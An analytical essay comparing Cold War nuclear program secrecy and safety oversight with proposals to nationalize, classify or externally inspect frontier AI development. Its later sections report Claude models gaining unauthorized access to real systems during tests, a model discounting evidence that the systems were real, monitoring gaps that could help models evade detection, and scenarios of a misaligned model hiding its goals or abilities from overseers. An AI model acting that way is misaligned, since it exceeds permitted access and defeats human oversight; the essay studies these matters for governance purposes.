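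Openness did make a difference afterward. The public learned of the accident the same day, not decades later as at Savannah River. The plant also had a heavy containment building that kept most of the radioactive material inside, which the Savannah River reactors lacked.

### Warhead safety

A warhead contains ordinary high explosives that compress the plutonium to start a nuclear explosion. In a fire or crash, those explosives can go off and scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion. This happened after US bomber accidents over Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

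In March 1968 the Defense Department set a new limit of one in a million, per warhead per accident, on the chance of a premature nuclear explosion. By 1972 engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the warheads' electrical systems, had developed a way to meet it.

They put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that electricity could cross only through two switches, called strong links. One closed when it received a code from the operator, and the other when it sensed the motion of a real flight. The engineers were confident that each switch would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of both happening was:

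1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A fire could damage both switches at once, which would make that calculation too optimistic. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part the warhead needed to detonate, which would fail at a lower temperature than the switches. A fire should then disable the warhead before the switches failed.

Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, had not known about many earlier accidents because the reports were secret and he had no access to them. Once he had read them, he pressed the government to replace or modify the older weapons.

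In the fall of 1974 Sandia formally questioned the safety of weapons on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff, as Stevens (2001) records in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. The armed services resisted changes because they preferred to spend money on new weapons and feared that safety devices would stop a weapon from working when they needed it. Their fear had some basis, because a safety mechanism in a 1960s submarine warhead had been so unreliable that the Navy had to replace the warheads. Sandia was under pressure too, and William Stevens, who had led its first department for warhead safety, writes that staff treated delivery dates as "absolute requirements".

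The government did not start modifying older weapons until 1984. The SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers, was a particular worry because a fire on the aircraft might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers had been raising concerns about it since 1974. The Air Force took it off the bombers on alert in June 1990, after the problem had become public.

### The Drell panel

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review warhead safety. They were independent of the weapons program's managers but knew the subject. Foster, for example, had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. The three published their general findings and put their assessment of individual weapons in a classified section.

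The House Armed Services Committee panel's report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. Reviews in 1985 and 1988 had raised similar concerns. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of US nuclear weapons had the modern electrical safety system. New computer models showed that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than experts had believed.

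The panel blamed the priority given to military requirements. It also found conflicts of interest in the safety reviews, because the service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing review groups for it, and most of their members reported to that service. The panel wanted separate "red teams" to look for faults and take unresolved disputes directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. It thought officials should have to show that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

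Some of the choices meant trading performance for safety. The new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile used a conventional explosive, although a much safer type was available. The safer explosive had about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so using it would have meant, for example, carrying seven warheads instead of eight or losing about 10 percent of the missile's range. In 1983 officials had judged the safety benefit too small to justify this, because crews loaded the missiles in isolated places. The panel asked for a new review.

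Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, took a more favorable view, calling the nuclear safety record "perfect" in his *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. The panel agreed that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but it warned that past success might partly reflect luck. Several years later, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by an advocacy group called the Los Alamos Study Group, reported that weapon retirements had largely resolved the panel's concerns. The end of the Cold War had made old weapons easier to give up, so the engineers and the panel don't deserve all the credit.

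Cleared insiders understood the faults without help from the public, but they lacked the power to make the armed services act. The Drell panel could not order changes either, but it reported to a committee of Congress and published its main conclusions.

### Setting the cases side by side

The ratings in this table are judgments, and the outcomes are of different kinds.

| Program | Secrecy | Independent regulator | Production pressure | Outcome |
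|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plants before 1988 | High | None for nuclear safety; some for waste, mainly after 1984 | High | Widespread contamination; some accidents hidden for decades |
| Naval reactors | High | None with power over reactor safety | Present, but a reactor failure would also cost the Navy a ship | No reported reactor accident that harmed the public; some contamination on land |
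| Civilian plants before 1975 | Low, with some studies withheld | None; the AEC was also the promoter | Political and commercial | Unpublished accident study; reactor at Bodega Head blocked |
| Civilian plants from 1975 | Low | Yes | Commercial | Partial meltdown in 1979, known the same day |
| Warhead design, 1968 to 1990 | High | None | High, with fixed delivery dates | No accidental nuclear explosion; known faults left for a decade or more |

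If the naval record is accurate, secrecy and self-regulation do not always cause serious public harm. Three Mile Island also shows that openness and a separate regulator do not always prevent accidents. Neither case shows what usually happens, and five rows are far too few to estimate how much a regulator reduces the risk.

The table can't isolate the effect of production pressure, because every program had some. The programs also used different technology. A plutonium plant produces liquid waste every day, while a naval reactor keeps nearly all its radioactive material sealed in its fuel. Part of the Navy's advantage may come from that difference rather than from better management.

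The selection is also biased by hindsight. People cite the Navy for its good record and Hanford for its bad one. A secret program that successfully hid its failures would not appear in the table. One that ran safely and attracted no allegations might also be missing, since no auditor would have had a reason to investigate it.

The histories do support a narrower explanation, which is that the programs differed in how they handled faults once someone had found them. At the weapons plants and in warhead design, staff often identified problems that the people in charge were slow to fix. In the Navy's program, one technical office had both the expertise to recognize a fault and the authority to order the repair. That arrangement needs a capable person in charge for a long time, but DOE's top post for nuclear weapons was vacant, or had only an acting head, for more than three years before October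 1990.

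## Proposals to nationalize or classify frontier AI, and what developers already withhold

The weapons plants and the Navy's reactors were both secret government programs, but they managed their hazards very differently. The effect of a government takeover of AI would therefore depend on details that most proposals leave open. Nationalization means government ownership or direct control of AI development. Classification is a separate choice that restricts who may know about the work, whoever owns it.

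### Rules for private laboratories

The mildest measures leave AI companies in private hands. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protect the weights of unreleased models. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but they can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

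Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supported California's SB 53 and later drafted a federal bill, which leaked. Under the draft, regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, and a threshold for special rules doesn't make smaller harms legal. The journalist Spencer Ackerman was therefore unfair to write that Anthropic thought a model should be permitted to harm up to 50 people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raises a stronger objection in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He doubts that the bill would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

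### Classified testing at the Department of Energy

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would make government testing secret but leave AI companies privately owned. DOE would have 90 days to set up a program of "standardized and classified testing". Any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. A company that refused would owe at least $1 million a day and could not lawfully release the model.

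The tests would measure the likelihood of several kinds of incident. One is loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to include a model that departs from its operators' rules. Another is "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives the people in charge of it, for example by hiding its abilities. A company could still release a model with alarming results as long as it had taken part in the tests and supplied what DOE requested. The release ban also would not stop a company from using a model internally, as Anthropic and other developers now do for much of their work.

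DOE would give each company a formal report on its results and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The bill does not require publication of individual test results. It does call for classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible", which could bring in reviewers with security clearances.

S. 2938 includes nationalization only as an option for study. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, DOE would have to propose ways to prevent or manage its development, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, act independently for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape human control. At first DOE would test other organizations' systems, but if it later ran a nationalized program, it would be both operator and regulator, as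 it still is at the nuclear weapons plants.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has not become law and will lapse if this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE is also an AI developer. President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and train AI models for research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it does not take over any company. Outside partners must follow classification and security rules when they work on the government's platform, but the order does not classify research they do elsewhere.

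The Genesis Mission was created by executive order, so it did not need a vote in Congress. If Congress passed S. 2938, the Department of Energy (DOE), which is building AI systems for science, would also test private companies' systems. The bill does not specify who would test DOE's own models.

### Public stakes and confiscation

Other proposals would change who owns the companies. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill in June 2026 that would give the government half ownership of AI companies. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", opposed the idea, but Trump hinted that he liked it. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, written by a critic of the plan, quotes Trump as saying that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. The federal government has not adopted the proposal.

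Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose public ownership if the two companies fail with investors. They want models that serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. Public ownership alone might not achieve this. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned technology. The early weapons complex fits this description, since the public owned the plants but had almost no say in how they were run.

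Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies. The column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few rich owners. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and named the Defense Production Act as the means of taking control.

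The Defense Production Act is a weak basis for confiscation. It mainly lets the government make companies fill its orders first, and Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Even under a new law, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate owners for any private property it took.

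Ackerman argues for control rather than secrecy. He complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs" and so cannot tell whether the companies' warnings about extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors. A nationalized program that classified its work would not address that complaint.

### A single national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. It proposed giving AI and cloud companies long-term government contracts, funding, and top priority for supplies. Despite the comparison, it did not call for government ownership or a secret laboratory, and its recommendations have no legal force.

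Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes something much closer to the original Manhattan Project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site to work in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information.

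Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option. In addition to citing security, he argues that no chief executive should have sole command of what may become the most powerful military technology. He also argues that competition could push private companies to neglect safety, while a government with a clear lead over its rivals could use part of that lead to work on safety problems.

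Under his plan, the AI companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. The government would not have to own them. Such arrangements resemble the weapons complex's use of contractors, but the AI companies could keep more of the property than Du Pont or Rockwell did.

Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. He admits that the government might not be competent to run his project and that hardly anyone has worked out its checks and balances. The essay does not propose a separate safety regulator.

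| Proposal or measure | What the government would control | Secrecy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reporting | Companies may redact their publications | California law |
| S. 2938 | Testing of private companies' models | Classified tests | Senate bill, not law |
| Genesis Mission | DOE's own AI platform | Classification rules apply on the platform | Executive order |
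| Senator Sanders's plan | Half of the ownership of AI companies | Not the plan's aim | Not law |
| The US-China commission's program | Contracts, funding and supply priority | Not specified | Recommendation only |
| Aschenbrenner's project | The merged laboratories, perhaps through contracts | Very strict | Essay only |
| Ackerman's confiscation | The companies themselves | Not the proposal's aim | Opinion column only |

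### The security case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a trained model is easy to copy. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The thief gets the result of all the research and training, and the owner can't take the copy back. In this respect AI may need stronger secrecy than nuclear weapons did.

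Theft could also make safety precautions useless. Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay to check the next model's safety, just as they learn that China has stolen the current one. Any delay would then give China time to overtake them. The thief would also decide which safeguards to keep on the stolen model. On this argument, security has to come first so that developers have time for safety checks.

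A private company probably could not keep out a major intelligence service that had made the model weights its top target. Aschenbrenner therefore wants government help with vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centers. The research also needs protection, because a spy who learned how to train models more efficiently could help a rival build its own.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how to secure a national program, describes all the leading US laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has gained access to them. If this is true, a foreign government may already know more about the companies' research than the public does. But outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because a successful spy has no reason to reveal it. The same difficulty applies to a prediction quoted in Axios' *Leopold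 Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026.

A rival can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Guarding the weights does not prevent this, because the answers come through the service that customers use. The owner has to detect and block the copying, limit who can use the model, or keep it off the market. Classifying a model would make it hard to distill, but would also prevent ordinary customers from using it.

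Misuse is the other main concern. Amodei says Anthropic has seen worrying results in tests of whether its models help people make biological weapons, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use them this way. The company puts safeguards on its public models, but someone who stole the weights could try to remove them.

These are good reasons to protect weights, some training methods and detailed instructions for causing harm, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that a model has behaved dangerously. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model broke into a computer might help someone else do the same.

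### What a Restricted Data law for AI would cover

An AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, the precedent Mark and Scher cite, could cover the weights and training methods of the most capable models, as well as results that reveal a dangerous ability.

Weights are the easiest of these to define. Congress could set a threshold such as the 10^26 operations in S. 2938, although as methods improved, developers would need less computing power to build equally capable models. Research is harder to define because a student might discover a more efficient training method on a small computer, and that method might improve both a translation program and a military model. If the law closely followed the rules for nuclear secrets, the student's notes would be secret as soon as they were written, even if no official had read them.

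If a law classifying frontier AI lacked a safety exception, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did, a record of a model disobeying its operators could become secret because it also revealed what the model could do. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to publish a basic account of each serious incident with the technical details removed.

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to classifying private AI work. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop people from publishing something before it is published. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped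 the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the government can make a private citizen's own work secret in this way.

Software raises another problem because people use it both to express ideas and to operate machines. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that an encryption program's source code was protected speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules, so this question also remained unresolved.

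The free-speech objection is strongest when the law would silence independent researchers, and weaker when it restricts people who chose to do secret work. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. A government project could require the same promise from its staff without classifying everyone else's research. Model weights might also get less free-speech protection than a research paper, because a file of billions of numbers conveys few ideas to a human reader, although people publish weights so that others can study them.

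### Evidence that METR saw and the public did not

Private companies already withhold much of this information without a secrecy law. The evidence about Anthropic is unusually good because the company has shown confidential material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The report also describes how the company monitors its models and where its evidence is weak. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version to examine misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend.

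Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In this case withholding information made a safety measure look better than it was. Anthropic may have had another reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor missed could help people or other models evade it. Still, readers of the public report could not see the problem. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight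 because they had only the internal report to work from.

METR has since gained more access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company computers and office space. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

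A company can limit what the public learns even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew where the gaps were.

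For this study, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs and interviews with researchers, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

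Anthropic's public report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording left out how close the estimate was to two, though it was not false.

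That difference could affect a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell which mattered more, as with the contaminated fish at Hanford.

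### Models that broke into real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills without the safeguards it puts on public versions. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had connected the models to the internet.

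Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model an internet connection. An outside evaluator, rather than the developer, disclosed this failure.

Anthropic found its first three cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer, and found a fourth incident. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The public learned of it about eight months after it happened,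 and might have waited longer if METR had not needed the files.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The check was very broad, but Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, and the search could have missed cases if Claude tends to overlook such behavior.

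Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In a letter to Congress, it said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor security and the models' own behavior, saying that the models had reasoned in a motivated way and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment added that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

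Mowshowitz lists the letter among the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. The episode shows that a company can disclose an event promptly and still describe its cause too favorably. The correction came while Congress, METR and outside critics were paying attention.

### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon's concern was therefore not unusual inside the company.

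When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked about the danger, Amodei said that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by a critic of the company. If Coxon had been unable to speak publicly, Amodei's account might have gone unchallenged.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

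Robinson's criticism deserves attention because the public relies on the reports Robinson's team wrote, though it does not show that any of those reports was false. A resignation is good evidence that an insider disagreed with a company's judgment, but proving that the company hid a failure requires identifying the failure and establishing who knew about it.

### Why disclosures cannot give a failure rate

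The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many occurred, what share it found, and what share of those it chose to report. If a company found half of its incidents and published half of those, the public would learn of only a quarter. In its July search, Anthropic found three of the four incidents it now acknowledges, but nobody can calculate what share of all its incidents that is, because the total is unknown.

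Comparisons between companies have the same problem. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and reports four break-ins may look more dangerous than one that never searches. As with the Navy's reports of minor reactor faults, a low count is reassuring only if outsiders know how thoroughly the company searched and what it had to report.

Published cases can still establish that a type of failure happens. The four incidents show that Claude models, without their usual safeguards, have entered real systems during tests. METR's October review shows that withheld evidence can change an expert's view of a safety measure. Neither the incidents nor the review can show how often other developers have had similar failures and not disclosed them.

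## Whether the precedent applies to AI, and how a secret program could be inspected

Private developers already withhold evidence that outsiders need to judge their models. People who expect a secret government program to do worse often cite the nuclear weapons complex. Their prediction assumes that the program would combine secrecy, self-regulation and pressure to produce, as the weapons plants did, and that the differences between AI and plutonium would not remove the danger. Even if both assumptions are true, the program would not be certain to fail, since the Navy's secret and largely self-regulated reactor program reports a good record.

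### How far the comparison holds

How closely a national AI program would resemble the weapons complex depends on its design. The project Aschenbrenner describes would resemble it closely, with strict secrecy, no separate safety regulator, and production pressure from a race against China. The classified tests in S. 2938 resemble it less, because the government would be testing other organizations' models.

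Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz (2025) collected these objections in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide a warning when the two technologies differ greatly.

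That is a fair defense of a warning, but a prediction also requires that the cause of the earlier failures operate in the new setting. At the weapons plants, people with a reason to keep production going controlled the information that might have stopped it. That problem doesn't depend on plutonium, so an AI program could easily have it too. But the technology does affect how outsiders might discover a failure and how much time they would have to respond.

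Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who has authority to act, how safety works in each field, and the idea of AI as a new Manhattan Project. Gibbons finds the analogy partly useful on authority. A President can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a launch could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, through people who misuse it.

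This objection limits how far the history of the weapons plants applies to AI. The plants delivered their products to the military, not the public, so their history is most relevant to what happens inside an AI laboratory before release and is of little use for understanding misuse by customers. Gibbons's worry about single decision-makers also applies to nationalization, which could replace several chief executives with one official.

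The historian Adam Tooze objects in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to find a story with a comforting end, such as a nuclear arms race that the superpowers managed. The story of the weapons complex can be comforting in the same way, since outsiders eventually found the contamination and Congress created the Safety Board. But those corrections took decades, and an AI failure might not leave that much time.

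### Too few people to catch a misaligned system

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a detailed case against secret development. He guessed that companies were typically announcing a new capability three to nine months after it first existed, and expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they, too, feared a shutdown.

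A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest model was pursuing the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because any of them could leak information. Kokotajlo thinks even self-interested leaders would tell the President early, since a President who had already agreed to the secrecy would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

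The argument depends on the risk that a misaligned model will try to stop its developers from noticing the misalignment. Developers can find and fix most faults, but one failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the model was more capable than its overseers and had wide access to their systems. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the arguments for their safety.

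These figures are guesses, and part of the forecast may be too gloomy. Anthropic now voluntarily gives METR's staff wide internal access, but a government project might not.

The nuclear record suggests that the small number of people who can read secret work is only part of the problem. Warhead engineers knew about dangerous faults for a decade or more but could not make the armed services act, and more readers would not have given them that power. The Navy managed its reactors with only about 300 headquarters and field engineers.

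However, the Navy's engineers understood their machines much better than anyone understands a frontier model. Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison with rockets, which still explode even though engineers can calculate their paths from known physical laws. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training. When experts understand a system poorly, a small group is more likely to share a mistaken assumption, so independent reviewers are more useful.

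### How secrecy distorted decisions in the 1940s

Secrecy can also mislead the government that imposes it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the failed effort to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled who had access to information, so he could win an argument by pointing out how little his opponents knew.

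Groves used this advantage in the debate over how long the US monopoly on the bomb would last. In late 1944 and early 1945, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly quickly. The project's secrecy rules stifled their dissent. Groves persuaded President Truman that the monopoly would last a long time, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

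Secrecy also left military planners with little idea of how many atomic bombs the United States had. In January 1946 they drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities. The plan required 98 bombs and another 98 in reserve, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

These were mistakes about strategy, not plant safety, and Groves's personality may explain some of them. Zaidi and Dafoe also accept that secrecy sometimes helps, such as by letting leaders make peaceful gestures that a hostile public would punish. But it is hard to contradict someone who controls the only full set of facts. In a secret AI program, the official who knew most about a model's faults might also be responsible for delivering it on time.

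This can happen even when officials mean well. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink. Deeks wants outsiders with different aims to have access and a voice, because they help correct those habits.

### What outsiders could detect

A flaw in an unreleased model leaves no trace like the plutonium in the soil around Rocky Flats. Outsiders would probably notice the data center because of how much power it uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible training run in 2030 that would need five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. But outsiders could not tell from the power use whether the model was deceiving its developers.

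Some failures would still be visible outside the program. For example, a model that broke into another organization's computers could leave traces in that organization's records. But the only evidence that a model had hidden its abilities during a test would be inside the program.

In one respect, AI failures could be easier to investigate than nuclear ones. Hanford's iodine-131 decayed before anyone measured how much children had absorbed. An AI program can store transcripts of what a model did and keep the model so that a later reviewer can repeat tests. Anthropic identified a January break-in the following August because it still had the transcripts. A secret program would have this advantage only if it kept its records, and outsiders would benefit only if they had a right to see them.

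Public release is another way to find faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen. If a million people each have ten conversations with the model, it should happen about ten times. Not every user would recognize or report the problem, but a fully classified program would lose this check altogether.

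Testing a model by releasing it is risky, because people may be hurt before anyone reports a fault. Release also doesn't test models that the developer uses only internally. A government program could get some of the benefit of release without publishing its weights. Kokotajlo suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model still in internal use. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, suggests letting many companies adapt a central project's models and sell access to them.

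### How fast a failure might unfold

The public learned about the melted fuel rods at Savannah River 18 years late, and the information was still useful for judging the plant. A report on an AI model might be useless after a much shorter delay, because developers could already have replaced the model or given it more control over their systems.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives several reasons to expect little warning. New abilities can surprise a model's own developers, and progress may come in sudden jumps. A powerful model could cause harm during training or while only its developers are using it. In the most extreme scenario, an AI would improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but says nobody has thoroughly refuted it.

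The Safety Board's methods would be much too slow for that scenario, since DOE has taken years to carry out some of the Board's recommendations. But some AI problems may develop slowly enough for inspectors to catch. The January break-in went unnoticed for seven months without becoming a catastrophe, and a monthly inspection of the transcripts could have found it sooner. An inspection system for AI would need both routine reviews and a way to stop work immediately.

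### Company secrecy and government oversight

A secret government program should be compared with real private companies, which also keep secrets. Some oversight laws apply only to the government. The Freedom of Information Act, for example, covers federal agencies but not private companies. It exempts properly classified material, so early requests might produce little, but citizens eventually used it to obtain the Green Run report.

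Federal agencies also have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can examine records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblowers' complaints. The Defense Department must send Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the department's inspector general and GAO could examine a project run through a defense contract, but doubts that either has enough expertise in AI.

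The history of the weapons complex is a reason not to expect too much of these tools. From the start, a congressional committee had a legal right to full information about the AEC. DOE had an inspector general throughout the 1980s, yet outside reviewers were still finding basic faults in its safety management.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, explains how AI could make the work of such overseers harder. Members of Congress may not know which incidents to ask about, and may lack the expertise to judge the answers. Both parties want to beat China, which makes them less interested in oversight. Existing rules for notifying Congress are also designed for distinct events, such as covert operations, while an AI system may run continuously.

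Patel and Deeks are concerned that the chief AI officers that security agencies now have must both promote the technology and make sure it is well tested. Patel and Deeks are writing mainly about agencies that use AI, but this concern would apply directly to an agency that built it. The AEC had a similar double role with civilian nuclear power.

Nationalization could also remove a check that private companies place on each other, since rivals have the expertise to recognize each other's failures and a reason to expose them. A merged project would have no domestic rivals, and Forethought warns that its leaders could abandon official checks more easily than a company can escape competition. Former employees might need permission to publish, which would leave them less free to criticize the project than Jacob Coxon was after leaving Anthropic.

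Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a single Western AI project would be good or bad, but leans against one because of the danger of concentrated power. A government program would probably be subject to stronger legal tools than the public has now, but with fewer independent experts to use them.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's plan

In the plan, Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a centralized government AGI project safer if one happens, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development.

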